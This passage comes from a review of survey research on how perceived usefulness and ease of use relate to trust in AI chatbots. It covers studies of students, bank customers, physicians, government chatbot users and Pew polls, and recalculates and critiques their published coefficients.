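| Cicin and Gürkan | 414 physicians, Türkiye, mid-2023 | Medical AI in general | 0.171 | 0.277 | About 36% |
| Bouyzourn and Birch | 115 students, United Kingdom, published 2025 | ChatGPT | 0.34 for expertise | 0.12 (not significant) | 43.9% |
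| Jiang and colleagues | 539 students, China, February 2026 | Generative AI | 0.49 | 0.18 | 40.5% |

These numbers are hard to compare because each model holds different things fixed. The bank survey has ten predictors besides usefulness and ease, while Jiang and colleagues added only age and gender. Three of the articles include enough correlations for a fairer comparison, in which usefulness and ease are the only predictors of trust:

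| Survey | Usefulness, at equal ease | Ease, at equal usefulness | Ease, including its route through usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alagarsamy and Mehrolia | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Cicin and Gürkan | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.51 |

On this basis, the two beliefs together explain about 22% of the variation in trust among the bank customers, 31% among the physicians and 39% among the Chinese students. These relationships are moderate, and most of the variation comes from other things, including perceived risk, other people's opinions and how trusting a person is in general.

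The comparison also makes the bank and physician surveys look more alike, because the gap between usefulness and ease in both is small enough to be chance. Usefulness is clearly ahead only among the Chinese students, as it was among the American ChatGPT users. Perhaps usefulness matters more for general-purpose chatbots, which people can use for almost anything, with widely varying results. But only these two surveys have trust questions that closely resemble questions about usefulness, so the wording may account for some of the lead.

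The last column adds the path from ease to usefulness in Davis's model. All five surveys in the first table omit this path and treat the two beliefs (or their nearest equivalents) as separate influences on trust, so their coefficients for ease exclude any effect it has through usefulness. With the path added, ease has a slightly larger total effect on trust than usefulness in all three surveys, even among the Chinese students, for whom its direct effect is less than half that of usefulness.

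That result needs the same caution as the total effect of subjective norms in Pitts and Motamedi's survey, because ease of use now comes first in the model. If some students are enthusiastic about technology and rate everything about it highly, the calculation will count part of their enthusiasm as an effect of ease of use. Still, a small direct coefficient is weak grounds for advising a bank against making its chatbot easier to use.

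### From a chatbot's features to trust

The surveys in the tables test only the link from the two beliefs to trust, not whether changing a feature of the chatbot, such as its screens or tone, would affect those beliefs.

Alagarsamy and Mehrolia did ask about some features, but entered them in the model alongside usefulness and ease of use. Interface design had a coefficient of −0.072, which was not significant, and they conclude that it doesn't influence trust. They suggest that customers pay little attention to the design because the banks' chatbots are so simple. But a better interface may raise trust by making a chatbot seem easier to use and more useful, and the coefficient would exclude that effect because the model holds ease and usefulness fixed.

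Their published correlations allow a rough version of the missing test, with one feature at a time as the starting point, usefulness and ease as the mediators, and no other predictors:

| Feature, as customers rated it | Through usefulness | Through ease | Direct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information quality | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Interface design | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

On these figures, perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use account for about 70% of the modest association between interface design and trust, but under 40% of the association between information quality and trust. The lower share for information quality makes some sense, since customers have good reason to trust a chatbot that gives accurate and up-to-date information, whether or not they get much use out of it.

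The calculation uses customers' ratings of features, so a high score for information quality doesn't mean that anyone checked the answers. The indirect effects would also shrink if the model included other beliefs correlated with usefulness, such as enjoyment and perceived risk. But the calculation does show that a feature can look irrelevant in a long list of predictors when it may be affecting the outcome indirectly through other predictors.

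Studies of health chatbots have looked more at how features affect trust, but most do not test whether perceived usefulness or ease of use explains the effect. In *(Why) Do We Trust AI?* (2024), Prakash tested a model with 202 people in India. Human-likeness, information quality, service quality and explainability all influenced their trust in the chatbot, as did a general disposition to trust technology. Explainability could affect trust because people find a chatbot more useful when they can follow its reasoning, or because they think it is more honest. A model that links features directly to trust cannot distinguish between these explanations.

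Human-likeness may work in another way altogether. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (2025), a rapid review, includes four articles on the subject, and they agree that patients trust chatbots and medical robots more when these have human traits. Two of the four attribute the extra trust to social presence. If that is right, a friendly tone could increase trust without making a chatbot seem any more useful. (The review groups 26 articles under the theme of "AI utility", but this includes human-likeness and privacy, so the number is not a count of studies that link usefulness to trust.)

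Among the Edinburgh students, by contrast, human-likeness had no significant correlation with trust in ChatGPT. Ella, a modern languages undergraduate, said that any attempt to seem human "makes me distrust it". The health studies and the Edinburgh survey differ in too many ways to identify the reason. People may want warmth from a chatbot that discusses their symptoms but have little use for it in one that summarises their reading.

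*The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) reports a complete mediation test, although it starts from a trait of the user. More socially anxious students thought chatbots were more intelligent, and students who thought so trusted them more. The indirect effect was 0.17, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.26, out of a total effect of 0.25. Perceived intelligence is closer to a belief about ability than to usefulness, but the finding complicates studies that start from a chatbot's features, since two people can judge the same chatbot's ability differently because of their own traits. Researchers who survey people only about the chatbot would attribute that difference to its features.

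## Does trust work through usefulness and ease of use?

In other models, such as Pitts and Motamedi's, trust affects intention to use through usefulness and sometimes ease of use. Surveys reasonably support the path through usefulness, although it accounts for only part of the link between trust and intention. The path through ease of use depends mostly on whether researchers model trust as affecting ease of use or the reverse.

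### Trust in an online shop

Gefen, Karahanna and Straub (2003), in *Trust and TAM in Online Shopping*, combined trust with TAM to explain why customers return to an online shop. They gave questionnaires to 400 students at an American business school and kept the 213 from students who had bought books or CDs online. Each student answered about the last online shop they had bought from, most often Amazon. The researchers chose books and CDs because buying them online takes little trust compared with buying a used car. If trust mattered for these purchases, it would probably matter for riskier ones too.

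Gefen and colleagues defined trust as the belief that the shop was honest, cared about its customers, knew its market and behaved predictably. Their questions on usefulness and ease of use were about the shop's website. They left out trust in the website because they thought a technology could be capable and reliable but could not have integrity or goodwill. Chatbot surveys usually ask about trust, usefulness and ease of use for the same program, so a person's overall opinion of it can more easily affect all the answers.

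In their model, ease of use leads to trust, for much the same reason as with a bank's chatbot. A customer who never meets a shop's staff has to judge the shop by its website, and a needlessly complicated site might even make her suspect that the shop is hiding something.

Trust then makes an online bookstore seem more useful, because the customer pays before the book arrives. A fast search page is of little use to her if she doubts that the book will come. Gefen and colleagues add that people who trust each other have less need to monitor each other.

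These are the path coefficients that Gefen and colleagues estimated with covariance-based SEM:

| From | To trust | To usefulness | To intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Trust | | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Usefulness | | | 0.40 |

The indirect effect of trust on intention through usefulness is 0.26 × 0.40, or about 0.10. The direct effect is 0.26, so the total is about 0.36. Usefulness therefore accounts for a little under 30% of the total effect, compared with about half in Pitts and Motamedi's survey of chatbot users.

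The direct path may be large partly because of how the survey measured intention. The two items were about using a credit card to buy from the shop and giving the shop information it needed to serve the customer better. People mostly do these things with shops they trust. Gefen and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers would call willingness to do them "trust" and treat the beliefs as its causes.

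### The cost of checking

The point about monitoring applies well to chatbots. Suppose a student asks a chatbot to summarise a long chapter and has the summary a minute later. If she trusts it, she has saved an hour of reading. If she doesn't, she reads the chapter anyway to check, and the chatbot has saved her nothing. The summary is the same in both cases, so the difference in usefulness comes from her trust. (She saves the hour even if the summary is wrong, at least until the exam.)

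The argument is strongest when checking an answer takes about as long as doing the task oneself, and much weaker when checking is quick. Tom, the computer science student who uses ChatGPT to debug his code, can run the program and see whether the bug is gone, so he can find ChatGPT useful without trusting it much. If this is right, trust should affect usefulness more for tasks that are hard to check. Surveys about chatbots in general cannot test this, because each answer covers both kinds of task.

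The argument is less convincing for ease of use. Checking a chatbot's answers takes effort, but Davis's ease of use is about the effort of operating the program. A student could find a chatbot very easy to operate and still spend an hour checking its answers.

Pitts and Motamedi's 2026 model has an arrow from trust to ease of use, while Gefen and colleagues drew it from ease to trust. The choice makes a large difference. With the arrow running from ease to trust, none of the effect of trust on the shoppers' intentions can pass through ease. Trust and ease had a correlation of 0.56, so if the arrow ran the other way and everything else stayed the same, trust would gain an extra indirect effect of about 0.26 through ease:

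(0.56 × 0.25) + (0.56 × 0.55 × 0.40) ≈ 0.26

This figure is rough because it ignores the other influences on ease of use in the model. But it is more than twice the effect through usefulness, and both come from the same answers.

There is some reason to prefer the original direction, from ease of use to trust. People learn within minutes how easy a program is to use, but they usually need more experience to judge whether its answers are reliable. But someone who already trusts the company behind a chatbot may be more patient with it and so find it easier to use.

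### Voice assistants and smart devices

*A meta-analysis of the impact of trust on technology acceptance model* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2011) combined earlier studies of trust and TAM. According to Choung, David and Ross (2022), in *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies*, it found that trust had a significant positive effect on the main TAM constructs. This is a useful baseline from before modern AI, although we would expect a positive association whether trust came before or after the other beliefs.

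Choung and colleagues then used two surveys to test whether trust leads people to see AI as more useful. The first, in late 2020, asked 312 undergraduates at a large university in the American Midwest about voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, which nearly all of them had used. The second, in April 2021, asked 640 American adults about "smart technologies" in general. This sample was chosen to match the population by age, sex and race. Both surveys predate ChatGPT. Voice assistants in 2020 mostly set timers, played music and answered simple questions, so their users had less to check than ChatGPT users do.

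The model goes from ease of use to trust to usefulness, as in the shopping study. It also places attitude, a general liking for the technology, between these beliefs and intention. Among the students, trust predicted usefulness with a coefficient of 0.39, and the total effect of trust on intention was 0.32.

Choung and colleagues label these coefficients as standardized, but they appear to be in points on the five-point scale. Ease comes first in the model, so its standardized total effect on intention should equal its correlation with intention, which was 0.50, but the article gives 0.63. Converted to standard deviations, the path from trust to usefulness is about 0.36 and the total effect of trust is about 0.26.

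The trust questions make the students' result harder to explain, because none was about whether voice assistants give correct answers. One was about whether the assistants offer information and services in the user's best interest, two were about the protection of personal data and privacy, and the last was about whether the authorities effectively control the companies involved. The effort of checking answers is therefore unlikely to be the main reason why students who trusted voice assistants found them more useful. Perhaps students who think their data is safe give the assistant access to their calendars and contacts, which lets it do more for them. Students with a generally good opinion of technology companies may also have given high ratings throughout.

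### How much of the effect goes through usefulness

The model has no direct path from trust to intention, so all of the effect of trust is indirect by design. But this is the only path missing from the model, so the usual test of model fit also tests whether the direct path is zero. The students' data showed no evidence of a direct path (*p* = 0.58).

The national survey by Choung and colleagues found a significant result (*p* = 0.03). They ran the model twice, once with trust in how well smart technologies work and once with trust in their honesty and goodwill. The published correlations imply a direct path of roughly 0.06 for the first kind of trust and −0.06 for the second. Choung and colleagues attribute the significant result to the large sample, which seems fair because the paths are tiny.

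Even if usefulness and attitude fully mediate the effect of trust, as these results might suggest, the mediation by attitude explains little. In the national survey, attitude and intention had a correlation of 0.85, so people who liked smart technologies also tended to plan to keep using them. Knowing that trust makes people like a technology therefore adds little to our understanding of why trust makes them want to use it.

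The surveys are easier to compare without attitude, which the settled version of TAM also leaves out. The table gives the effect of trust on intention, in standard deviations, for a model in which ease of use comes before trust. The figures for the shoppers come from the published coefficients, and the others are calculated from the correlations that Choung and colleagues report.

| Survey | What people trusted | Through usefulness | Direct | Total |
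|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gefen and colleagues, 213 shoppers | The shop's honesty, care, competence and predictability | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Choung and colleagues, 312 students | Voice assistants, mainly on privacy | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Choung and colleagues, 640 adults | How well smart technologies work | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Choung and colleagues, 640 adults | The honesty and goodwill of smart technologies | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

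The effect through usefulness is modest but fairly steady. Pitts and Motamedi's 2026 figure for chatbots, 0.165, is in the same range, even though their model puts trust before ease of use and includes two more predictors. The direct effect varies more, perhaps because the surveys measured trust and intention so differently. The evidence across different technologies and samples therefore supports the claim that trust works through usefulness, provided that trust comes before usefulness, but not the claim that it works only that way.

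### Trust in competence and trust in good intentions

People might trust a chatbot because it works well or because it seems honest and well-meaning, and these two kinds of trust could affect perceived usefulness differently. In the national survey, Choung and colleagues measured "functionality trust" with items such as whether smart technologies are reliable, and "human-like trust" with items such as whether they "care about our well-being".

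They conclude that functionality trust has the larger total effect on intention, 0.42 against 0.36. This difference comes almost entirely from the units. People's answers about functionality varied less, so a one-point difference on that scale was larger relative to the spread of answers. Measured in standard deviations, the total effects in their model are about 0.37 and 0.36.

Each of these models includes only one kind of trust, and the two kinds have a correlation of 0.75, so either can serve as a proxy for much of the other. *Understanding human-AI trust in education* (Pitts and Motamedi, 2025) includes both in one model. It uses the same survey of 229 students as their 2026 article, with extra questions. "Human-like trust" covers the chatbot's ability, benevolence and integrity, and "system-like trust" covers its functionality, helpfulness and reliability. The four items called "trust"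 in the 2026 article are called "trusting intention" here, which suits the items' wording better.

Earlier research found that human-like trust mattered more for Facebook and Airbnb, where people deal with other people, and that system-like trust mattered more for Microsoft Excel. Pitts and Motamedi expected chatbots to be like Facebook because chatbots hold conversations and respond in a personal way. The researchers therefore predicted that human-like trust would be the stronger influence on all four outcomes they measured.

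The prediction held only for trusting intention, where human-like trust had a stronger effect than system-like trust (0.539 against 0.378). The two kinds of trust had similar effects on enjoyment. For usefulness, the coefficient for human-like trust was 0.266, and the published correlations imply about 0.62 for system-like trust. With both kinds of trust in the model, system-like trust had a clear effect on students' intention to use a chatbot, but human-like trust did not (0.056, *p* = 0.520).

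In the same comparison for the American adults, the correlations imply coefficients of about 0.43 for functionality trust and 0.27 for human-like trust when these are the only predictors of usefulness. The scales don't match exactly, because Pitts and Motamedi count ability as part of human-like trust, while Choung and colleagues put competence under functionality. Even so, both surveys suggest that people find AI useful mainly when they believe it works, and that belief in its good intentions adds less.

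This is what one would expect if trust makes a chatbot more useful by saving people from checking its answers. A student who thinks a chatbot means well but often gets things wrong still has to check them.

The link between system-like trust and usefulness may also be partly a matter of definition. System-like trust includes helpfulness, the belief that the chatbot gives adequate support, which is very close to finding it useful. System-like trust and usefulness had a correlation of 0.838, high enough to fail the Fornell–Larcker check. Pitts and Motamedi take this as a preliminary sign of a theoretical relationship between the two. Human-like and system-like trust also failed the check, with a correlation of 0.823. Pitts and Motamedi accept that these two types of trust may overlap, so the exact split between their effects is uncertain.

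### Trust as a mediator, a separate influence or a moderator

In the shopping study and in Choung and colleagues' surveys, trust also mediates the effect of ease of use on intention. Among the shoppers, the total effect of ease on intention is 0.57, of which about 0.10 (18%) passes through trust. The share is about 20% for the students who rated voice assistants and nearly 30% for the adults who rated smart technologies. Trust is therefore a minor mediator of ease in these surveys.

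Neither study's model includes a path from usefulness to trust. If that path replaced the one from trust to usefulness, the indirect effect of usefulness through trust would be about 0.09, based on the shoppers' correlations. This is almost the same as the 0.10 for trust through usefulness in the original model, so the correlations alone give no reason to prefer either order.

*Investigating the Impact of User Trust on the Adoption and Use* (Choudhury and Shamszare, 2023) seems to provide the second half of such a chain for ChatGPT. Choudhury and Shamszare surveyed the same 607 American users for this paper and their 2024 article. Trust predicted intention with a coefficient of 0.711 in the 2023 paper, and usefulness predicted trust with a coefficient of 0.598 in the 2024 article. Multiplying the two would not establish that trust mediates the effect of usefulness on intention, because neither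 model has a direct path from usefulness to intention. The path from trust to intention therefore includes whatever usefulness contributes independently, and the product could be far too large.

Choudhury and Shamszare also summarise two earlier chatbot studies in which trust plays different roles. In Mostafa and Kasamani's 2021 study, ease of use, social influence and compatibility increased people's initial trust, which then increased their intention to use chatbots, so trust mediated the effect of ease of use on intention. In Kasilingam's 2020 study of shopping chatbots on smartphones, usefulness and ease of use influenced people's attitude to the chatbots, but only attitude, trust and personal innovativeness directly influenced their intention to use them. In this model, a shopper could think a chatbot very useful and still avoid it because she doesn't trust it, without either opinion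 changing the other.

A further possibility is that trust is a moderator, and changes how much usefulness matters. Researchers test this by adding a product term to the equation for intention:

Intention = b₁ × usefulness + b₂ × trust + b₃ × (usefulness × trust) + e

With standardized scores, the effect of usefulness for a given person is b₁ + b₃ × trust. If b₁ were 0.4 and b₃ were 0.1, the effect would be 0.5 for someone one standard deviation above the average in trust and 0.3 for someone one standard deviation below. A positive b₃ would make sense if people act on a chatbot's usefulness only when they also trust it, and a negative one if people who trust a chatbot are happy to use it without a clear benefit but doubters need to see one.

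Surveys of students who use ChatGPT have had mixed results on how trust changes the effects of usefulness and ease of use on attitude. In Malaysia, trust seemed to weaken both effects. In Bangladesh, it weakened the effect of usefulness but strengthened that of ease of use. The weakening may partly reflect the limits of the questionnaire. Students who trust ChatGPT a lot may already rate their attitude near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for usefulness to raise it.

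If trust moderates the effect of ease of use by strengthening it, then ease of use has more effect on the attitudes of students who trust ChatGPT. This does not necessarily mean that those students find ChatGPT easier to use.

### From intention to use

Most of these studies measured people's intention to use chatbots but not their actual use. Choudhury and Shamszare also asked people how often they used ChatGPT, on a scale from once a month to almost every day. Trust predicted intention much better than it predicted use. The model explained 50.5% of the variation in intention but only 9.8% of the variation in use.

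The article gives two figures for the effect of trust on use and is inconsistent about what they mean. Its abstract gives 0.221 as the path coefficient and then 0.302 as the "direct effect". The numbers fit together if 0.221 is the direct effect and 0.302 is the total:

0.221 + (0.711 × 0.114) = 0.302

The effect of intention on use is 0.114 and barely significant, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.229. The indirect effect through intention is about 0.08, not the 0.113 that the article reports. The reported figure is nearly identical to the effect of intention on use alone.

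In this model, intention adds less than one percentage point to the variation in use explained, because trust alone would explain about 9.1%. The correlation between intention and use is about 0.27, lower than the 0.35 that Davis and colleagues found between people's first plans to use office software and their use of it.

The link between trust and intention is strong partly because the questions about intention overlap with the definition of trust. Choudhury and Shamszare define trust as a willingness to take chances based on ChatGPT's recommendations. One of their three items for intention is about willingness to make decisions based on those recommendations, which is almost the same thing. Another is about using ChatGPT for health questions, and only the third is about using it in future. The HTMT ratio for trust and intention was 0.896, just under the limit of 0.90, and its interval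 reaches 0.962.

The weak link with use is also partly a result of the survey's design. The survey included only people who used ChatGPT at least once a month. This left out people who had tried it and given up or had avoided it, and distrust may be more common among them. Leaving them out narrows the range of both trust and use, which usually lowers a correlation. The survey also measured use with a single question that had four possible answers, and people may not remember accurately how often they use a chatbot.

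When Choudhury and Shamszare asked what encouraged people to use ChatGPT, the top three factors were ease of use, usefulness and accessibility, and trustworthiness came fourth. People are not always good judges of their own motives, but this order is plausible for regular users. How often people use a chatbot also depends on how often they have a task for it. An office worker might use ChatGPT every day to draft emails but check every line, while someone who trusts it completely might have only one question a month.

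## Does the general public's trust follow usefulness and ease of use?

Most of the surveys described so far covered students, bank customers, physicians or people who already used ChatGPT. Fewer studies cover ordinary citizens, and the main ones concern chatbots and other AI services run by governments. In the most informative one, Estonians who expected a government chatbot to be useful also tended to trust it. There is very little evidence on whether ease of use builds the public's trust. Polls show that a growing share of Americans use chatbots, although most have little confidence in the companies that develop AI.

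### Who the earlier surveys leave out

Pitts and Motamedi surveyed young people who had nearly all used a chatbot, and Choudhury and Shamszare surveyed only regular ChatGPT users. But in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, a nationally representative survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February 2026, 51% said they did not use chatbots. About three quarters of people aged 65 and over never use one.

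In their Pew report, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues asked non-users about five possible reasons for not using chatbots. Six in ten said lack of interest was a major reason, and concerns about privacy and accuracy came next. Fewer than a third cited not knowing how to use a chatbot as a major reason, and fewer than a fifth cited fear of being judged.

These reasons roughly match the constructs in the acceptance models. Lack of interest is close to low perceived usefulness, although people can be uninterested in a tool they know would help them. Worries about privacy and accuracy concern trust, and not knowing how to use a chatbot concerns ease of use. On this reading, low perceived usefulness and low trust keep more people away from chatbots than difficulty does. About half of adults are non-users, so difficulty is a major barrier for at most a sixth of all adults.

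About seven in ten non-users said they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, including 40% who said it was not at all likely. A survey of users misses these people almost entirely.

Leaving out non-users can distort the link between usefulness and trust. Suppose that half of 400 adults find chatbots useful and half trust them, and that the two opinions are unrelated, so each of the four combinations has 100 people. Everyone uses chatbots except the 100 who neither find them useful nor trust them. Among the 300 users, half of those who find chatbots useful trust them, but all of those who don't find them useful trust them, because otherwise they wouldn't be users. A researcher who surveyed only users would conclude that finding a chatbot useful makes people trust it less.

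In practice, people also use chatbots out of curiosity or because an employer expects it. But this kind of selection lowers the correlation, so surveys of users may underestimate how closely trust and usefulness are related in the whole population. Adding non-users creates another problem, because they have little experience to draw on and their ratings of usefulness and trust may both reflect a general opinion of AI.

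### Passports and doctors in Estonia

Government services are a good setting for studying the public because almost everyone uses them at some point. In a 2020 experiment, Aoki used an online panel to study the Japanese public's initial trust in government chatbots. According to the summary in *When citizens meet the chatbot* (Alishani and Homburg, 2025), people were fairly optimistic about chatbots that answer predictable questions, such as how to separate waste, and more sceptical about chatbots that deal with parental support, which requires judgement. The experiment predates ChatGPT, but it suggests that people may trust a chatbot for one task and not for another.

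Alishani and Homburg ran their own study in Estonia in the summer of 2024, with 1,058 members of a market research panel. Participants were aged 18 to 84, with an average age of 49. Each read two short stories, or vignettes, about Bürokratt, a network of chatbots that the Estonian government is developing. In the first, Keith asks Bürokratt how to renew his passport. In the second, Elise has had a cough and trouble breathing for a few days, and Bürokratt suggests a lung specialist and books an appointment.

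After each story, people rated how useful Bürokratt would be to them, whether they trusted it and whether they would do as the character did. They didn't need to have used a government chatbot, so people who avoid them could take part. The table gives the coefficients for intention, which appear to be in points on the seven-point scale:

| Predictor of intention | Passport information | Doctor's appointment |
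|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | 0.748 | 0.194 |
| Trust in the chatbot | 0.097 | 0.629 |
| Trust in the government | 0.034 (not significant) | 0.037 (not significant) |
| Privacy concerns | −0.038 (not significant) | −0.058 |
| Variation explained by the full model | 71.6% | 48.8% |

Usefulness mattered far more than trust in the passport story, while the reverse was true in the doctor story. One plausible reason is that a mistake could do more harm in the doctor story. Bad advice about a passport might mean a wasted trip, and Keith can check it on an official website. Elise can't easily tell whether a lung specialist is the right doctor for her, and a wrong referral could delay treatment. But the stories differ in other ways too, and everyone read the passport story first, so this explanation is tentative.

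The model treats usefulness and trust as separate influences on intention and doesn't test whether one leads to the other. The published variance inflation factors imply a correlation between the two of roughly 0.7 for the passport and a little under 0.6 for the doctor. Both are higher than the 0.42 among Indian bank customers, so the link between usefulness and trust is not limited to students or regular users.

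Some of the link between usefulness and trust probably comes from similar questions. One trust item was about whether Bürokratt would provide "the necessary help" to find medical assistance, and one usefulness item was about whether it would be useful for finding medical assistance. It would be odd to agree with only one. Alishani and Homburg did not measure ease of use separately, so their study can't show whether it affects trust.

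In the experimental part of the study, Alishani and Homburg randomly varied whether Bürokratt explained its answer and how much personal information it asked for. In some versions of the first story, for example, Bürokratt explains that Keith must give his fingerprints in person because he last did so six years ago. The explanation had a coefficient of 0.039 in the passport story and 0.071 in the doctor story, neither of them significant. The standard errors are small enough to make an effect of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

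Alishani and Homburg conclude that explanations did not make people more willing to use the chatbot, but the calculation doesn't quite support this. As with interface design in the survey of bank customers, the coefficient leaves out any effect that works through usefulness or trust, both of which people rated after reading the story. Simply comparing the average intention to use the chatbot between people who did and didn't read an explanation would be more informative.

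### Trust in the government behind the chatbot

A citizen who uses a government chatbot depends on both the program and the government that runs it, and may trust one more than the other. The Estonians' average trust in their government was 3.23 out of 7, while their average trust in Bürokratt was 4.47 for the passport and 4.73 for the doctor. The questions were different, so the size of the gap means little, but people clearly didn't rate the chatbot as low as the government.

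Trust in the government also had almost no effect on intention in the Estonian model. The model holds trust in the chatbot fixed, though, so this estimate leaves out any effect that trust in the government may have by making people trust its chatbot more.

*Trusting Humans or Bots?* (2025) tests this idea, which researchers call trust transfer, in a study of 318 Chinese citizens using scenarios with either a human official or a chatbot. With the chatbot, people saw more risk and were less willing to use the service. Those who trusted the government more also trusted the online service more. This link was stronger for the chatbot than for the human official only when people saw little risk in the chatbot.

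The Chinese and Estonian results are compatible. Trust in a government could make its chatbot seem more trustworthy but have no further effect on whether people plan to use it. If so, a distrusted government would find it harder to win trust for its chatbot, however useful the chatbot was.

Comparing the chatbot with a human official is also more realistic than asking about the chatbot alone. Alishani and Homburg did not offer people an alternative such as an office visit or a website, a limitation they acknowledge. Someone might find a chatbot useful and trustworthy and still prefer to talk to a person. *Trusting Humans or Bots?* cites earlier research in which people were up to 18.1% less willing to contact a public body when a chatbot replaced human staff.

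### Surveys in Jordan, Sri Lanka and Bangkok

Other studies of citizens use the same kinds of models as the student surveys, and they differ in the same way on where in the model they place trust.

Mohamad, Hughes and colleagues treated trust as one of many separate influences on intention in *Examining the factors influencing citizen adoption of e-government chatbot services in Jordan*. They surveyed people in four Jordanian cities in the summer of 2022 and again in early 2023, and 319 people completed both surveys. The government's chatbot, SanadJO, runs on Facebook Messenger. Users type "Hello" and then choose a public body and a service from numbered lists, so using it is quite unlike asking ChatGPT a question.

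Usefulness had a coefficient of 0.144 for intention to use the chatbot, ease of use 0.125 and trust 0.093. Usefulness and ease of use also affected intention indirectly, through people's general attitude to the chatbot. Including this indirect effect raises the coefficient to about 0.21 for usefulness and about 0.15 for ease of use. Ease of use therefore seems to matter to these citizens, but the model has no path from either belief to trust, so it does not test whether people trust SanadJO because they find it useful or easy to use.

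Even the effects on intention call for caution. All 11 predictors of intention in the model were significant, with p-values between 0.021 and 0.048. It is unusual for so many p-values to fall just under the 0.05 cut-off, and several of the effects might not hold up in another sample.

Mohamad and colleagues used the second survey to compare people's plans with the use they reported months later. Intention predicted use only weakly, with a coefficient of 0.155, as it did among American ChatGPT users. In separate analyses by gender, the coefficient was 0.287 for men and about zero for women.

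The Jordanian sample is also less representative than "citizens" suggests. Only 13 of the 319 participants were over 50, and 73% had at least a bachelor's degree. All of them had used a government chatbot by the second survey, so the sample again left out people who had refused to try one, whose distrust might be most informative.

Rathnayake, Nguyen and Ahn (2025) treated trust as a starting point in *Factors Influencing AI Chatbot Adoption in Government Administration*, which analysed 207 responses from Sri Lanka. People who trusted government chatbots more also found them easier to use, and people who found them easier to use found them more useful. Trust was higher among people who reported more social influence. Pitts and Motamedi's model of students has the same order, and here too the association between trust and ease of use would also fit a model in which ease of use leads to trust.

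A survey in Bangkok comes closest to treating trust as the outcome and ease of use as the mediator. In *AI in Public Service and Citizen Trust*, Chamdrempadejsuk, Pruekpiti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 500 people who had used AI services in five districts. The main service was Traffy Fondue, where residents report city problems. AI analyses each complaint and sends it to the responsible office.

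In their model, AI use affects trust both directly (0.41) and indirectly through "user experience" (0.24). Good experiences with the service therefore appear to account for a fair part of the link between AI use and trust, as one would expect if ease of use builds trust.

The labels are misleading, though. The "AI use" items covered convenience, accuracy, friendliness and speed, not how often people used the service, so they already included some of what other researchers call ease of use. "User experience" covered whether the system was easy to understand, stable, secure and satisfying overall, and rating a service as secure already expresses some trust in it.

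The survey's measure of trust also covered trust in the district office, including its fairness, honesty and accountability. A resident whose complaint leads to a quick repair has good reason to think better of the office, whether or not she trusts the AI that sorted the complaint.

The sizes of the effects are uncertain too. Chamdrempadejsuk and colleagues report a total effect of 0.74, but the direct effect and the effect through user experience add up to only 0.65. Their model also includes effects through service quality and transparency. Multiplying the published coefficients gives about 0.29 and 0.22 for these effects. Including them brings the total to 1.16, so the figures can't all come from one consistent model.

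### Rising use and low confidence

Population polls include non-users and people of all ages, but they rarely measure the constructs in the acceptance models. According to Pew Research Center, the share of US adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026. The question's wording changed between the surveys, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. Use of ChatGPT alone rose from 34% to 44% between 2025 and 2026, with a similar change in wording.

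Many users find chatbots useful. Among all adults, 30% said chatbots help their productivity and only 5% said they hurt it. Since 49% of adults use chatbots, about six in ten users think chatbots make them more productive. Most users also seem to find chatbots manageable. Gottfried and colleagues report that about one in ten adults, or about a fifth of users, use chatbots but have little or no confidence in their ability to use them.

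Confidence in the companies did not rise with use. In both 2024 and 2026, 59% of adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In 2026, 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure. Over the next 20 years, 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society, 40% a negative one, and 31% both equally.

Some Americans use chatbots despite having little confidence in the companies behind them, but the published percentages don't establish how many. If 49% of adults use chatbots and 59% have little confidence in the companies, the overlap could be anywhere from 8% to 49% of adults. Most users could in principle be confident in the companies, with the doubters mainly among non-users.

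The overlap is much clearer for hopes about society. Even if every optimist used chatbots, users who don't expect AI to affect society positively would make up at least 33% of adults, or two thirds of all users. Many of them may expect a mixture of good and bad, or be unsure, but most users are evidently not motivated by enthusiasm for what AI will do to the country.

### Different kinds of trust

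These results don't contradict the finding that people trust a chatbot more when they find it useful, because the questions are about different things:

| What people judged | What the question covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot | Whether Bürokratt would give accurate suggestions and the necessary help | Average 4.47 (passport) and 4.73 (doctor) out of 7 |
| The government running it | Whether the Estonian government is trustworthy and keeps its promises | Average 3.23 out of 7 |
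| AI companies | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% had little or none |
| AI's future effects | AI's impact on society over 20 years | 16% positive, 40% negative |

A person can hold these opinions separately. An accountant might trust a chatbot to explain a tax rule because its explanations have been right before, distrust the company that made it because she doesn't know what it does with her questions, and worry that AI will put her colleagues out of work. Her honest answers would look pessimistic in a Pew survey and favourable in a questionnaire about usefulness and trust.

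The kinds of trust may still affect each other. If the accountant keeps clients' details out of her questions because she distrusts the company, the chatbot's answers will be less specific and less useful to her. Privacy concerns may therefore connect trust in a company with the perceived usefulness of its product. A poll with separate questions about each can't show how strong this connection is.

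Average trust can also be low even where people who find a chatbot more useful trust it more. For example, trust in a chatbot's answers could be half a point higher for each extra point of usefulness both in a country where average trust is 2 out of 5 and in one where it is 4. Low average trust would contradict a model only if the model predicted that everyone who finds a chatbot useful trusts it a lot, and none of the models predicts this.

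The idea that trust follows usefulness would be more doubtful if the same people came to find chatbots more useful over several years but didn't trust their answers more. Pew's figures somewhat resemble this pattern, since use rose and confidence did not. But Pew measured confidence in companies rather than in chatbots' answers, and the published figures are totals for the population, so an increase in trust among some people could cancel out a decrease among others.

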